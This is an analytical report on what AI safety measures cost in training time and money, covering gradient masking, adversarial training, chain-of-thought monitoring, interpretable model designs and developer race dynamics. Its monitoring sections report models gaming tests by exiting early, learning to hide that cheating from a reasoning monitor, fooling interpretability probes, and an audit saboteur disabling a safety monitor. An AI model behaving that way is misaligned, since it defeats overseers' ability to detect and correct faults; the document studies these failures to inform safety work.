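The drawbacks of this approach have already shrunk. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) removed virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine". The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general educational text. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues' version consistently did less damage to the rest of the model than the original. The original blocks signals as they travel back through the network, which also disturbs weights that should learn normally. The newer version calculates every adjustment as usual, then discards the unwanted ones.

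Masking could avoid the need for a second training run. A hospital or vaccine laboratory might need biological knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public. If the developer used filtering, it would have to train two models, nearly doubling the amount of training. Masking produces both models from one run, because the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion. Its 5% overhead is small compared with that of a second run.

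The 5% overhead may not hold for a leading model, though. The test models were orders of magnitude smaller, and the researchers measured prediction errors because models this small can't do the dangerous tasks. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how the computing overhead changes with size.

### Adversarial training

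In adversarial training, a program searches for an input that makes the model fail, and the model then trains on that input. The search usually takes several steps. At each one, the program runs the model, calculates which small change to the input would make the failure worse, and applies it. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with k search steps before each update takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

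Adversarial training with four attack steps takes five times as much computation as ordinary training. Over a whole training run, that would set a developer back by about a year and a half. But developers of language models can limit adversarial training to a short final stage. If that stage would normally take 1% of the run's computation, four attack steps add 4%, which sets the developer back by about 13 days.

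Researchers have reduced the multiple in several ways, mostly for image classifiers. Using a single attack step lowers it to two, although the model may then learn to resist that one-step attack and still fail against a longer search. "Free" adversarial training avoids the extra step by using each backward pass through the network to update both the input and the weights. It repeats every batch several times to build up the attack and goes through the whole dataset fewer times to compensate, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

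Text poses a further problem because words can't be changed by small amounts, so a search may have to try many substitutions and run the model on each. Latent adversarial training avoids this by changing the model's activations, which vary smoothly. O'Brien and colleagues used it as one of their safeguards, with attacks at six layers and four attack steps per training step. They combined it with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. The combination resisted some attacks through the prompt better than circuit breaking alone, but was otherwise about as good. They decided against a related technique partly because it required a lot of computation. In this setting, five times the computation brought a modest improvement, so the manager could reasonably object to using the method for a full run.

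### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model while it trained on programming tasks. The model had found two ways to pass tests without doing the work. One was to exit the program before all the tests had run. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

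Penalising the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating. The researchers tried this on a less advanced model, which earned a reward only if its code passed the tests and its reasoning didn't trigger the monitor. Early on, the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the monitor. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but it had learned not to mention this in its reasoning, so the monitor caught almost none of it.

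A developer who wants to keep the monitor useful therefore has to avoid putting training pressure on the reasoning. It gives up the early improvement from training against the monitor. It may also have to avoid rewarding shorter reasoning, which would make answers cheaper but give the monitor less to read. It can't train the reasoning to be fit for customers to see, so it has to hide the reasoning or use another model to summarise it. Baker and colleagues call such drawbacks a monitorability tax, though none of them adds computation to the training run.

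OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how developers can choose to give up some efficiency and ability to make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Deploying the small model takes more computation per answer and sacrifices a little ability. For example, if a model with a tenth of the weights needs 15 times as many words, each answer takes about 50% more computation. But the small model takes less computation to train, so this safety measure could make training faster. The comparison leaves out the longer wait that users may face for answers, and OpenAI trained each model only once.

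How much developers will have to give up to keep models' reasoning readable depends on how easily it becomes unreadable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards only results, may stop favouring readable reasoning, and that new designs could let models reason in their activations without writing anything down. If such a design halved the computation needed for training, a developer who refused to use it would fall about seven and a half months behind.

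So far, ordinary reinforcement learning has done little damage to monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, followed two of OpenAI's large training runs and found that the reasoning became easier to monitor early on and mostly stayed that way, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. When they rewarded a model for obscure reasoning, it wrote much less and eventually produced filler words such as "Weasel". A narrower penalty, for mentioning any of three topics, reduced monitorability on only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect this was because the topics seldom came up in training, so the result is weak evidence that a narrow penalty is harmless. OpenAI has since released data and code for many of these tests and reported results in its system cards for models up to GPT-5.4. Other developers can use the tests to check how a change in training affects their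 monitors before they commit to it.

### Training on interpretability signals

Developers may be tempted to use interpretability tools the same way, by rewarding a model for activations that look honest. Hubinger's proposal to build checks into training, so that deception never develops, is similar. If it worked, developers would have fewer faults to investigate before release and fewer finished models to repair or throw away.

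The overhead depends on what produces the signal, and a probe adds almost none. In Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and the discussion below it, the signal can in principle come from anything that turns activations into a score, even a team of people who pause training and study the model for a week at every step. With 100,000 training steps, that would take about 1,900 years. In practice, the signal has to come from something fast and automatic, which may also be easier to fool.

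The objection to training against an interpretability tool is that the model learns to fool the tool. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train on what the model produces and never on the tool for examining how it got there, because they rely on that tool to detect misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this view, though it used written reasoning rather than activations.

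People who still want to train against a deception probe point out that its signal can enter training in different ways. The riskiest is to add the probe's score directly to the loss that training minimises. Training then adjusts the activations themselves, and because a simple probe reads only one direction among thousands, rotating the model's representation of deception slightly is enough for the probe to miss it. This is a much easier change for training to make than removing the deception.

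Reinforcement learning applies the pressure less directly, by strengthening some of the model's existing behaviors. Suppose a model cheats on 16 of 32 attempts and a probe catches 95% of the cheating. About 17 attempts go unflagged, and probably only one of them is a cheat, so early in training the model's honest work is mostly what gets strengthened. But the probe's misses can accumulate. If undetected cheating earns more reward than honest work, each round makes it more common, and a probe that caught 95% of the cheating at the start may catch very little by the end. Baker and colleagues also applied their monitor through the reward, and it still failed.

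Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. His defence applies to a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain, which he thinks keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn in different ways. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that something in the brain reads that belief and produces a reward signal. In his view, the signal changes what the person wants rather than what they believe, so it puts no direct pressure on the part being read to become harder to read.

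He doesn't claim this is safe. If the system happens to deceive somebody in a way the tool misses, the reward can still reinforce the deception. People also find ways around their own social instincts. A language model has no obvious boundary between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested using gradient routing to create one, so that the interpretability reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such weights exist, or whether a model built to have them would be as capable.

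A calculation with made-up numbers shows how well the technique would have to work. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 70 produce sound models, 20 produce models with a fault that the tool can detect, and 10 produce models with a fault that it can't. A developer who uses the tool only for checking discards the 20 with detectable faults. Of the 80 models left to release, 10 are faulty, or 12.5%. The developer also needs an average of 1.25 runs per release, and the extra quarter of a run takes about 74 days.

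A developer who trains on the tool's output saves that time, but in the worst case the tool can no longer find anything. If training cures 18 of the 20 detectable faults and hides the other two, 12% of the releases are faulty, which is slightly better than checking and discarding. If it hides three, 13% are faulty, which is slightly worse. Training on the output has to cure at least seven out of eight detectable faults to be as safe. And since repairing a model often takes less time than training a new one, the time saved would probably be less than 74 days.

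Many developers will prefer something in between. When Anthropic found suspicious activations in Mythos Preview's training conversations, it could look for the flaw in the exercise and fix it, without rewarding the model for different activations. Baker and colleagues similarly repaired their programming tasks after the monitor flagged cheating. They note that this still puts slight pressure on the model, because the repaired flaws are the ones the monitor can detect, but they found no sign of harm. A developer who does train on one tool can at least keep another out of training and test whether it still works on planted faults.

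The setbacks in the table assume that g is 3 and the developer's budget is fixed.

| Measure | Overhead | Setback | What it buys | Has engineering cut the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5–20% of the underlying model's development cost (Leike's guess for InstructGPT) | 16–61 days, before counting the gain in usefulness | Answers that people prefer, and practice at refusing dangerous requests | Yes: OpenAI's process went from about nine months to under three |
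| Data filtering | 0.83% at 6.9 billion weights | 3 days, or none if done in advance | Ignorance of a chosen subject that is hard to reverse | Yes: keywords spare the classifier about 92% of documents |
| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% at 254 million weights | 16–19 days | Removal that tolerates labelling mistakes, and two versions from one run | Yes, compared with the original gradient routing, but only in small models |
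| Adversarial training | About k times the cost of the stage that uses it | With k = 4, 1.5 years for a whole run or 13 days for a stage that is 1% of it | Resistance to inputs designed to make the model fail | Yes: from k + 1 times the ordinary cost to about two or even one, sometimes with weaker protection |
| Unoptimised reasoning | No added training computation; costlier answers and missed improvements | Depends on the improvements given up | A monitor that caught 95% of two known cheats instead of 60% | Not clearly; a smaller model that reasons for longer is one way to pay |
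| Interpretability signal in the reward | Close to zero with a probe | Close to zero | Fewer faults to find later, if the model doesn't learn to hide them | Computation is already cheap; the possible loss of the tool is the main cost |

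## Models built to be easier to interpret

Safety measures that add work to training usually aim to make a model behave better. A developer can also spend more on training to get a model whose internals are easier to read, hoping to spend less before release on tools and investigators' time.

Ordinary models are hard to interpret largely because of superposition, in which concepts share neurons (the individual units in a model's MLPs). Training produces this sharing because a model predicts better if it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. A design that is easier to interpret has to discourage the sharing or add a component in which concepts don't share units.

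### Anthropic's SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one function inside Anthropic's models. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each activation by its softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers taking most of the total:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A concept spread over many neurons is therefore weakened much more than a concept that has its own neuron.

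On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. To make up the difference, a developer would need 43–100% more weights and a similar increase in computation for the same amount of text. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales each list of activations to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. With both changes, training was less than 1% slower.

Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%, which would cut the time needed to find one by about 40%. In the largest model, with about 50 billion weights, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60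 that could easily be chance.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that LayerNorm had restored performance by bringing back superposition, because it can enlarge the faint patterns that SoLU shrinks. One researcher sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, mostly where the neuron was only weakly active. He did not sort them blind, so the evidence is informal. If the suspicion is correct, an auditor who looked only at the clear neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

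*Interpretability isn't Free* argues that something like this was bound to happen. If a network benefits from having more concepts than neurons, giving each neuron a single meaning must reduce performance at a fixed size. If the performance recovers, neurons are probably sharing concepts again. The post quotes the blogger Gwern: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." A reader's comment below the post suggests that interpretability might not reduce performance if cleanly separated parts help a model learn.

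Anthropic's researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it isn't. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, includes a warning that interpretability methods have often turned out to work less well than researchers first thought.

### Weight-sparse transformers

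OpenAI took a more drastic approach, training models in which most weights are zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with full matrices and gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

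The researchers trained small models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. At the same level of error, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in comparable ordinary models. In the quotation-mark circuit, which has nine connections, one neuron detects an opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

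Fully explaining a circuit took about a day of one researcher's work, and the researchers tried only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. An attribution graph takes a few hours but explains a single prompt, while a circuit explains every prompt of a certain kind. Circuits therefore save researchers time because fewer explanations are needed.

One circuit also revealed a fault in how the model determined the number of brackets needed to close a list. The model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and a stray bracket in a comment would inflate it. Both changes caused errors, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

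*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a model built to be easier to interpret needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both in training and in use. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a developer on a fixed budget would need four to six years to make up the difference.

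Chips can't skip the zeros efficiently, because they multiply matrices quickly by moving whole blocks of numbers at once, and the nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units and about 60 trillion outside them, so computation that can't use the matrix units runs about 16 times slower. A chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to route each one separately, which would leave less room for arithmetic circuits. The researchers expect better software and training methods to narrow the gap, but not to close it. They also haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

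They therefore suggest using a sparse model as a tool for studying an ordinary one. They train the two with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between them at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and both tests used models with only four layers.

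To save computation, a developer could train such a sparse model only on text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception. Customers would still use the ordinary model, so the sparse one would add computation when the check is set up, but not each time a customer gets an answer. The two models might work differently on some inputs, and the auditors' explanation would then be wrong for the model customers use.

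### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI models, claims that making a model readable can add much less overhead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of writing strictly from left to right.

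The company left most of the network as it was and added a concept module just before the final step, where the model scores every possible next token. The module splits the activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from named concepts, u comes from unnamed concepts that the model learns, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each token's score is a sum of contributions from individual concepts plus a remainder. Software can calculate how much each concept raised or lowered the score and exactly how the score would change if one were removed from the sum.

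Guide Labs got the names by building a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

The module contains about 4% of Steerling's weights. For a fixed list of concepts, it grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the model grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the module's share would fall below 1% in the largest models, assuming that 33,000 named concepts are still enough. With ten times as many concepts of both kinds, the module would add roughly 40% to a model of Steerling's size. For comparison, the largest autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million features.

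Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling scored about 11% below their mean of 57.8%, close to the 10% gap the company claims, and 23% below the best of them. After being trained to follow instructions, Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, 26% below the mean of five peers.

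These comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. Steerling's peers used different data, different training methods and more computation, and any of these differences could explain a weak result. For example, Madsen and colleagues attribute Steerling's initially poor mathematics and programming to too little of both in its training text.

The module did cause some problems. Late in training, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, which hadn't happened in trials with 1 billion weights. Some rarer concepts also stayed inactive however strongly the researchers pushed them. Training on another 150 billion tokens, an eighth of the original amount, reduced the overlap and made the model respond better, while also adding mathematics and code. A developer trying this design at the frontier would risk similar surprises on a far more expensive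 run.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

The paper's boldest claim is that the overhead of interpretability does not grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and autoregressive models (which write one token after another) with and without the concept module, over three orders of magnitude of computation. They found that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a "small, fixed" amount.

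A fixed shift in an exponent isn't a fixed cost, however. Suppose an ordinary model trained with computation C reaches a loss of a × C^(−p), and a readable one reaches b × C^(−q). To match the ordinary model, the readable one needs x times as much computation, where

x = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q − 1)

The multiple x is constant only if p and q are equal. If q is smaller than p, it grows without limit. The measured exponents are 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it for autoregressive models, and 0.053 and 0.072 for diffusion models. In both cases q is larger, so x shrinks:

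| What stays fixed as models grow | What happens to the computing multiple |
|---|---|
| The exponent (p = q) | It stays constant |
| The gap in loss | It grows slowly: with exponents of 0.06 and a gap of 0.05, from 1.32 at a loss of 3 to 1.51 at a loss of 2 |
| The measured shift for autoregressive models | It falls by about 28% with every tenfold increase in computation |
| The measured shift for diffusion models | It falls by about 46% with every tenfold increase |

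Taken literally, the result is better than the company claims. An autoregressive model that needed twice as much computation with the module would need no extra at 128 times the scale, and at larger scales it would need less computation with the module than without it. It is hard to see why constraining a model would have that effect.

The more likely explanation is the relative size of the concept module in the smallest models. At 10 million weights, the module makes up about 89% of the total, so the model needs roughly nine times as much computation per token as it would without the module. At 8 billion weights, the module adds about 4%. This extra computation falls steeply across the experiments because the list of concepts has a fixed size, and it can't keep falling this way once the module's share is close to zero. Madsen and colleagues also say that the fixed list probably makes the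 slopes too steep. At large scale, the remaining disadvantage is the ability a model loses by having to express its predictions through concepts, and the exponents provide little information about that loss.

Steerling provides a rough test of extrapolating from the small diffusion models. A straight-line extrapolation predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. With an exponent of 0.072, the line reaches 2.72 with about a fourteenth of the computation that Steerling used. A curve that levels off predicted 2.61, which is much closer. Steerling's training text and schedule differed from those of the small models, so the slope doesn't explain the whole error, but the error is still a good reason not to trust the shrinking multiple.

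The experiments are therefore evidence against the overhead growing sharply with model size, at least up to the sizes tested. They don't establish whether the multiple at frontier scale is constant, slowly growing or close to one. The obvious next experiment is to train a version of Steerling on the same text without the module. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so training this version would cost roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

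### What readable concepts would reveal

A pre-deployment check looks for faults such as sabotage, cheating on tests or good behaviour that depends on being watched. Steerling's named concepts describe the content and style of text, from Mediterranean cuisine to sarcasm, so a label for deception would mark passages about deception rather than deceptive behaviour by the model. When one of the saboteurs in Anthropic's January audit disabled a safety monitor, the concepts behind its code might have been ordinary ones such as Python and error handling.

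Named concepts should be more useful for detecting when a model makes a decision for an improper reason. If a model that assesses loan applications relies on a concept for the applicant's sex, that concept's contribution should be visible in the sum. But Madsen and colleagues warn of leakage, in which a concept carries information not reflected in its name, such as a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum would then correctly show how much the "sports" concept mattered, but the auditor would still miss the discrimination.

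Other faults could be in the model's unnamed parts. By the company's measure, the concept module accounts for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions, but that includes the unnamed concepts. The other eighth comes from the remainder ε, whose size is at least visible, an improvement on SoLU. The researchers randomly drop the remainder during training so that the model relies more on the concepts. As with other training on interpretability signals, this could push information into misleading places instead of making it clearer.

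The module also comes at the end of the network, so it shows what the model is about to express but not how it got there. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that one such layer can't be used to trace a bad output to the step that caused it. He proposes several readable checkpoints throughout the computation. For example, an AI agent handling refunds would have a checkpoint where an auditor could inspect and change the amount before the agent paid it. He doesn't want the whole network to be readable, because it could represent far fewer concepts if every direction had a single meaning. But existing models of the kind he favours mostly work in narrow fields, and nobody has a general vocabulary for the checkpoints.

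Madsen and colleagues don't promise "total mechanistic transparency". They measure how well the module predicts labels and how closely its concepts match related words, but not the chance of catching a planted fault. The bracket-counting circuit is better evidence that reading a model can expose a fault, but it required a model that used at least a hundred times as much compute as necessary.

### Which route costs less

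The first Gemma Scope suite took 15% of training computation, or less than 0.4% for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. Steerling's module takes about 4% and covers one layer. Readable training therefore has to speed up investigation or improve detection enough to justify the extra computation per layer.

In the earlier example, a check with 200 leads cost about $200,000 for 800 hours of investigators' work and about $129 million in revenue lost to the week's delay. The table shows the largest training bill at which the extra computation would still pay for itself, on the generous assumption that a readable model would eliminate all of that work or all of that delay. It leaves out the small cost of tools for the ordinary model.

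| Design | Extra computation | Added to a 100-day run on the same chips | Largest bill if it saves the 800 hours | Largest bill if it saves the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm, or a concept module in a very large model | 1% | 1 day | $20 million | $12.9 billion |
| Steerling's concept module | 4% | 4 days | $5 million | $3.2 billion |
| SoLU alone | 43–100% | 43–100 days | $200,000–$470,000 | $129–300 million |
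| Weight-sparse model | 100 times as much in total | 27 years | $2,000 | $1.3 million |

The figures don't include any loss of ability from adding a concept module to a model of the same size, which could easily matter more than the 4% the module adds to training time. Even without counting that loss, saving investigators' pay can't justify a readable design for a large model. Saving a week might, if the module removes the delay, because a 104-day run with no wait finishes three days before a 100-day run followed by a week's wait.

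Over ten successive runs, though, the 4% overhead adds up to 40 days, while the check still delays the tenth model by only a week. If each run has to wait for the previous model's check, the checks add 70 days in total, and the readable design is faster again.

A built-in module also adds computing costs every time the model answers, while a developer can stop running autoencoders once the check is over. Anthropic has a contract for about $3.1 billion of computing power a month. If all of that capacity ran a model with a 4% overhead, the module would use $124 million of it every month, nearly the cost of the week's delay. At 1%, it would use $31 million.

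Building a model to be readable therefore looks best for small models that people will have many questions about, such as a bank's model whose every decision may need an explanation. For a frontier model, the case for readability depends mainly on whether it helps investigators catch more faults. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a fault the other tests miss, and that catching it would avoid a $14 billion loss. Raising the chance of catching it from 50% to 80% is then worth $84 million, about 400 times the investigators' pay. A developer that trained both Steerling and its twin could plant the same faults in each and measure how much the concept module improves detection.

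## Competition and the price of being slower than rivals

The break-even condition values a day of delay at the revenue a developer loses that day, but a developer with close rivals could lose more. While its model waits, customers may switch to a competitor and build their products around the competitor's model. The developer then has less money for its next model and less influence over how the industry and governments treat AI. If the developer that waited was the careful one, a less careful company now leads, and the delay may have made everyone less safe.

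Anthropic's leaders make a version of this argument. In an October 2026 post on X, Amodei said Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, but only if it is at the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Calvin's list of complaints, which includes a blunter version from the company, "you can't do safety from second place".

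Customers switch models quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the traffic it lost was probably cheaper. But Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it owes that money even if customers leave.

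### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a game in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

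Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.7, e is 0.6, and both teams know all this. If A chooses full safety, its score is zero, and B can win with any safety level below 0.7. The table shows what B gains by racing at each level A might choose:

| A's safety | B can win with safety just under | Value to B of winning | Value to B of letting A win | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
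| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Race |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | Race |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Let A win |

A would rather win than be overtaken, so it keeps cutting its safety until B gives up, which happens when A's safety reaches 0.5. A then wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, or if e were 0.3, A could keep full safety. If neither team cared who won, neither would cut safety at all.

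Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
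| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, to the researchers' surprise, more knowledge of teams' capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions, and so does a weak team that knows it is weak. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can be sure only that cutting precautions makes its own AI more dangerous. Developers today are closest to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, because public benchmarks compare their AI systems.

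The danger falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the 67% for two teams in the last column drops to 23%. In practice, the importance of a two-week check therefore depends on how much a two-week delay affects who wins the race.

### Whether a careful leader makes things worse

In this example, a developer that commits to full safety loses the race but makes disaster less likely, so the example doesn't support the claim that caution only lets a careless rival win. Suppose A promises full safety and keeps the promise whatever B does. B then wins with a safety level just under 0.7, since it has no reason to cut safety further than winning requires. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 30%, although A is worse off because it values the outcome at 0.28 instead of 0.5. With e at 0.6, A's promise reduces the chance of disaster for any lead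 below 0.375.

The result is different if B keeps its safety at 0.1 whatever A does, which gives B a score of 0.6. If A keeps its safety above 0.4, B wins and the chance of disaster is 90%. If A cuts its safety to just under 0.4, A wins and the chance of disaster is 60%, so cutting safety to stay ahead is the less dangerous choice.

The argument for keeping up depends on why rivals are careless. If they cut safety because of competition, as people involved said happened when OpenAI shortened its testing times, a leader that slows down relieves some of the pressure on them. If they don't believe in the danger, a leader that slows down lets them get ahead. Real companies probably include both kinds, and we can't tell from the game which is more common.

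### Costs that every rival bears

If a regulator requires both teams to have a safety level of 0.9, A's score falls to 0.1 and B's to −0.2. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is only 10%. The outcome is worth 0.9 to A instead of 0.5, and 0.36 to B instead of 0.2, so both teams gain from the rule, although neither would adopt that safety level on its own.

B would still like to cheat, because it could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.6, and would then get 0.6 instead of 0.36. If inspectors catch such cheating half the time and let A win when they do, the fine has to exceed 0.24, or about a quarter of the value of building a successful AI, to deter B. A smaller fine would deter B only if inspectors caught cheating more often.

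The objection from competition is about costs that rivals don't bear. If a company is 60 days ahead and everyone has to wait 14 days, it is still 60 days ahead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by Yeni Şafak, that safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic can't remove by itself.

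A shared rule can still favour some companies. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic, after its $81 billion share offering, can easily afford government testing and mandatory waits, while a lab trying to catch up would pay the same with far less money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but half the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year. Exempting companies far from the frontier would avoid much of this problem, though they would face the costs as they got close.

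A company that says it can slow down only if others do has good reason to lobby for a strong common rule. Critics doubt that Anthropic has done so. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before it leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei called for much stricter federal rules.

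### How much lead a delay uses up

Suppose a company is 120 days ahead of its nearest rival and checks each model for two weeks before release. If research continues during the checks, the lead that customers see falls to 106 days and stays there. If every training run has to wait for the previous check to finish, the lead shrinks by two weeks with each model. After eight models it is eight days, and the ninth model comes out after the rival's.

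Anthropic held Mythos back for much longer, from February to June 2026, and Amodei said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. According to Constantin, Anthropic released the model generally once it had stronger safeguards against its use in hacking. Until then, Anthropic gave access only to partners working on cyber defence. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* puts their number at roughly 50, including Apple, Microsoft and Google.

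Amodei estimated the lost lead himself while defending the company, and his estimate refers to its lead in the market. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, so the model could still speed up research on later models during the hold. The company gave up sales and reputation, but probably much less of its technical lead.

Anthropic may not have given up many sales by holding Mythos back, either. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably contributed to the decision. A few days before announcing Mythos, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent programs, and its website had been down for 1.27% of the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours. Big Technology also asks whether talk of danger was used to hide the shortage. If its chips were already fully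 used, Anthropic could have sold Mythos only by serving less of something else. Danger and the shortage could both have motivated the hold, but the shortage makes it a poor measure of what a company with spare chips would lose.

The revenue figures also give little sign of a large loss. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when Mythos was off general sale most of the time, and by 45% in the third, when it was available. Revenue might have grown even faster in the second quarter with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic didn't drive customers away by holding back its best model for four months.

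### Slow steps that have nothing to do with safety

Two weeks spent fixing bugs, testing a new pricing plan or waiting for chips reduce a company's lead over its rivals as much as two weeks of interpretability checks. A manager who accepts the delay for bug-fixing but rejects it for the checks must think the checks achieve less, so the disagreement is about how useful the checks are.

Releasing sooner doesn't always help a company's position, either, since customers may dislike the new model or find it unreliable. Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users disliking Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. One daily user of coding agents, who writes Tech Trenches, went back from Opus 4.6 to 4.5 within weeks because the newer model had stopped following instructions, though this is only one customer's experience.

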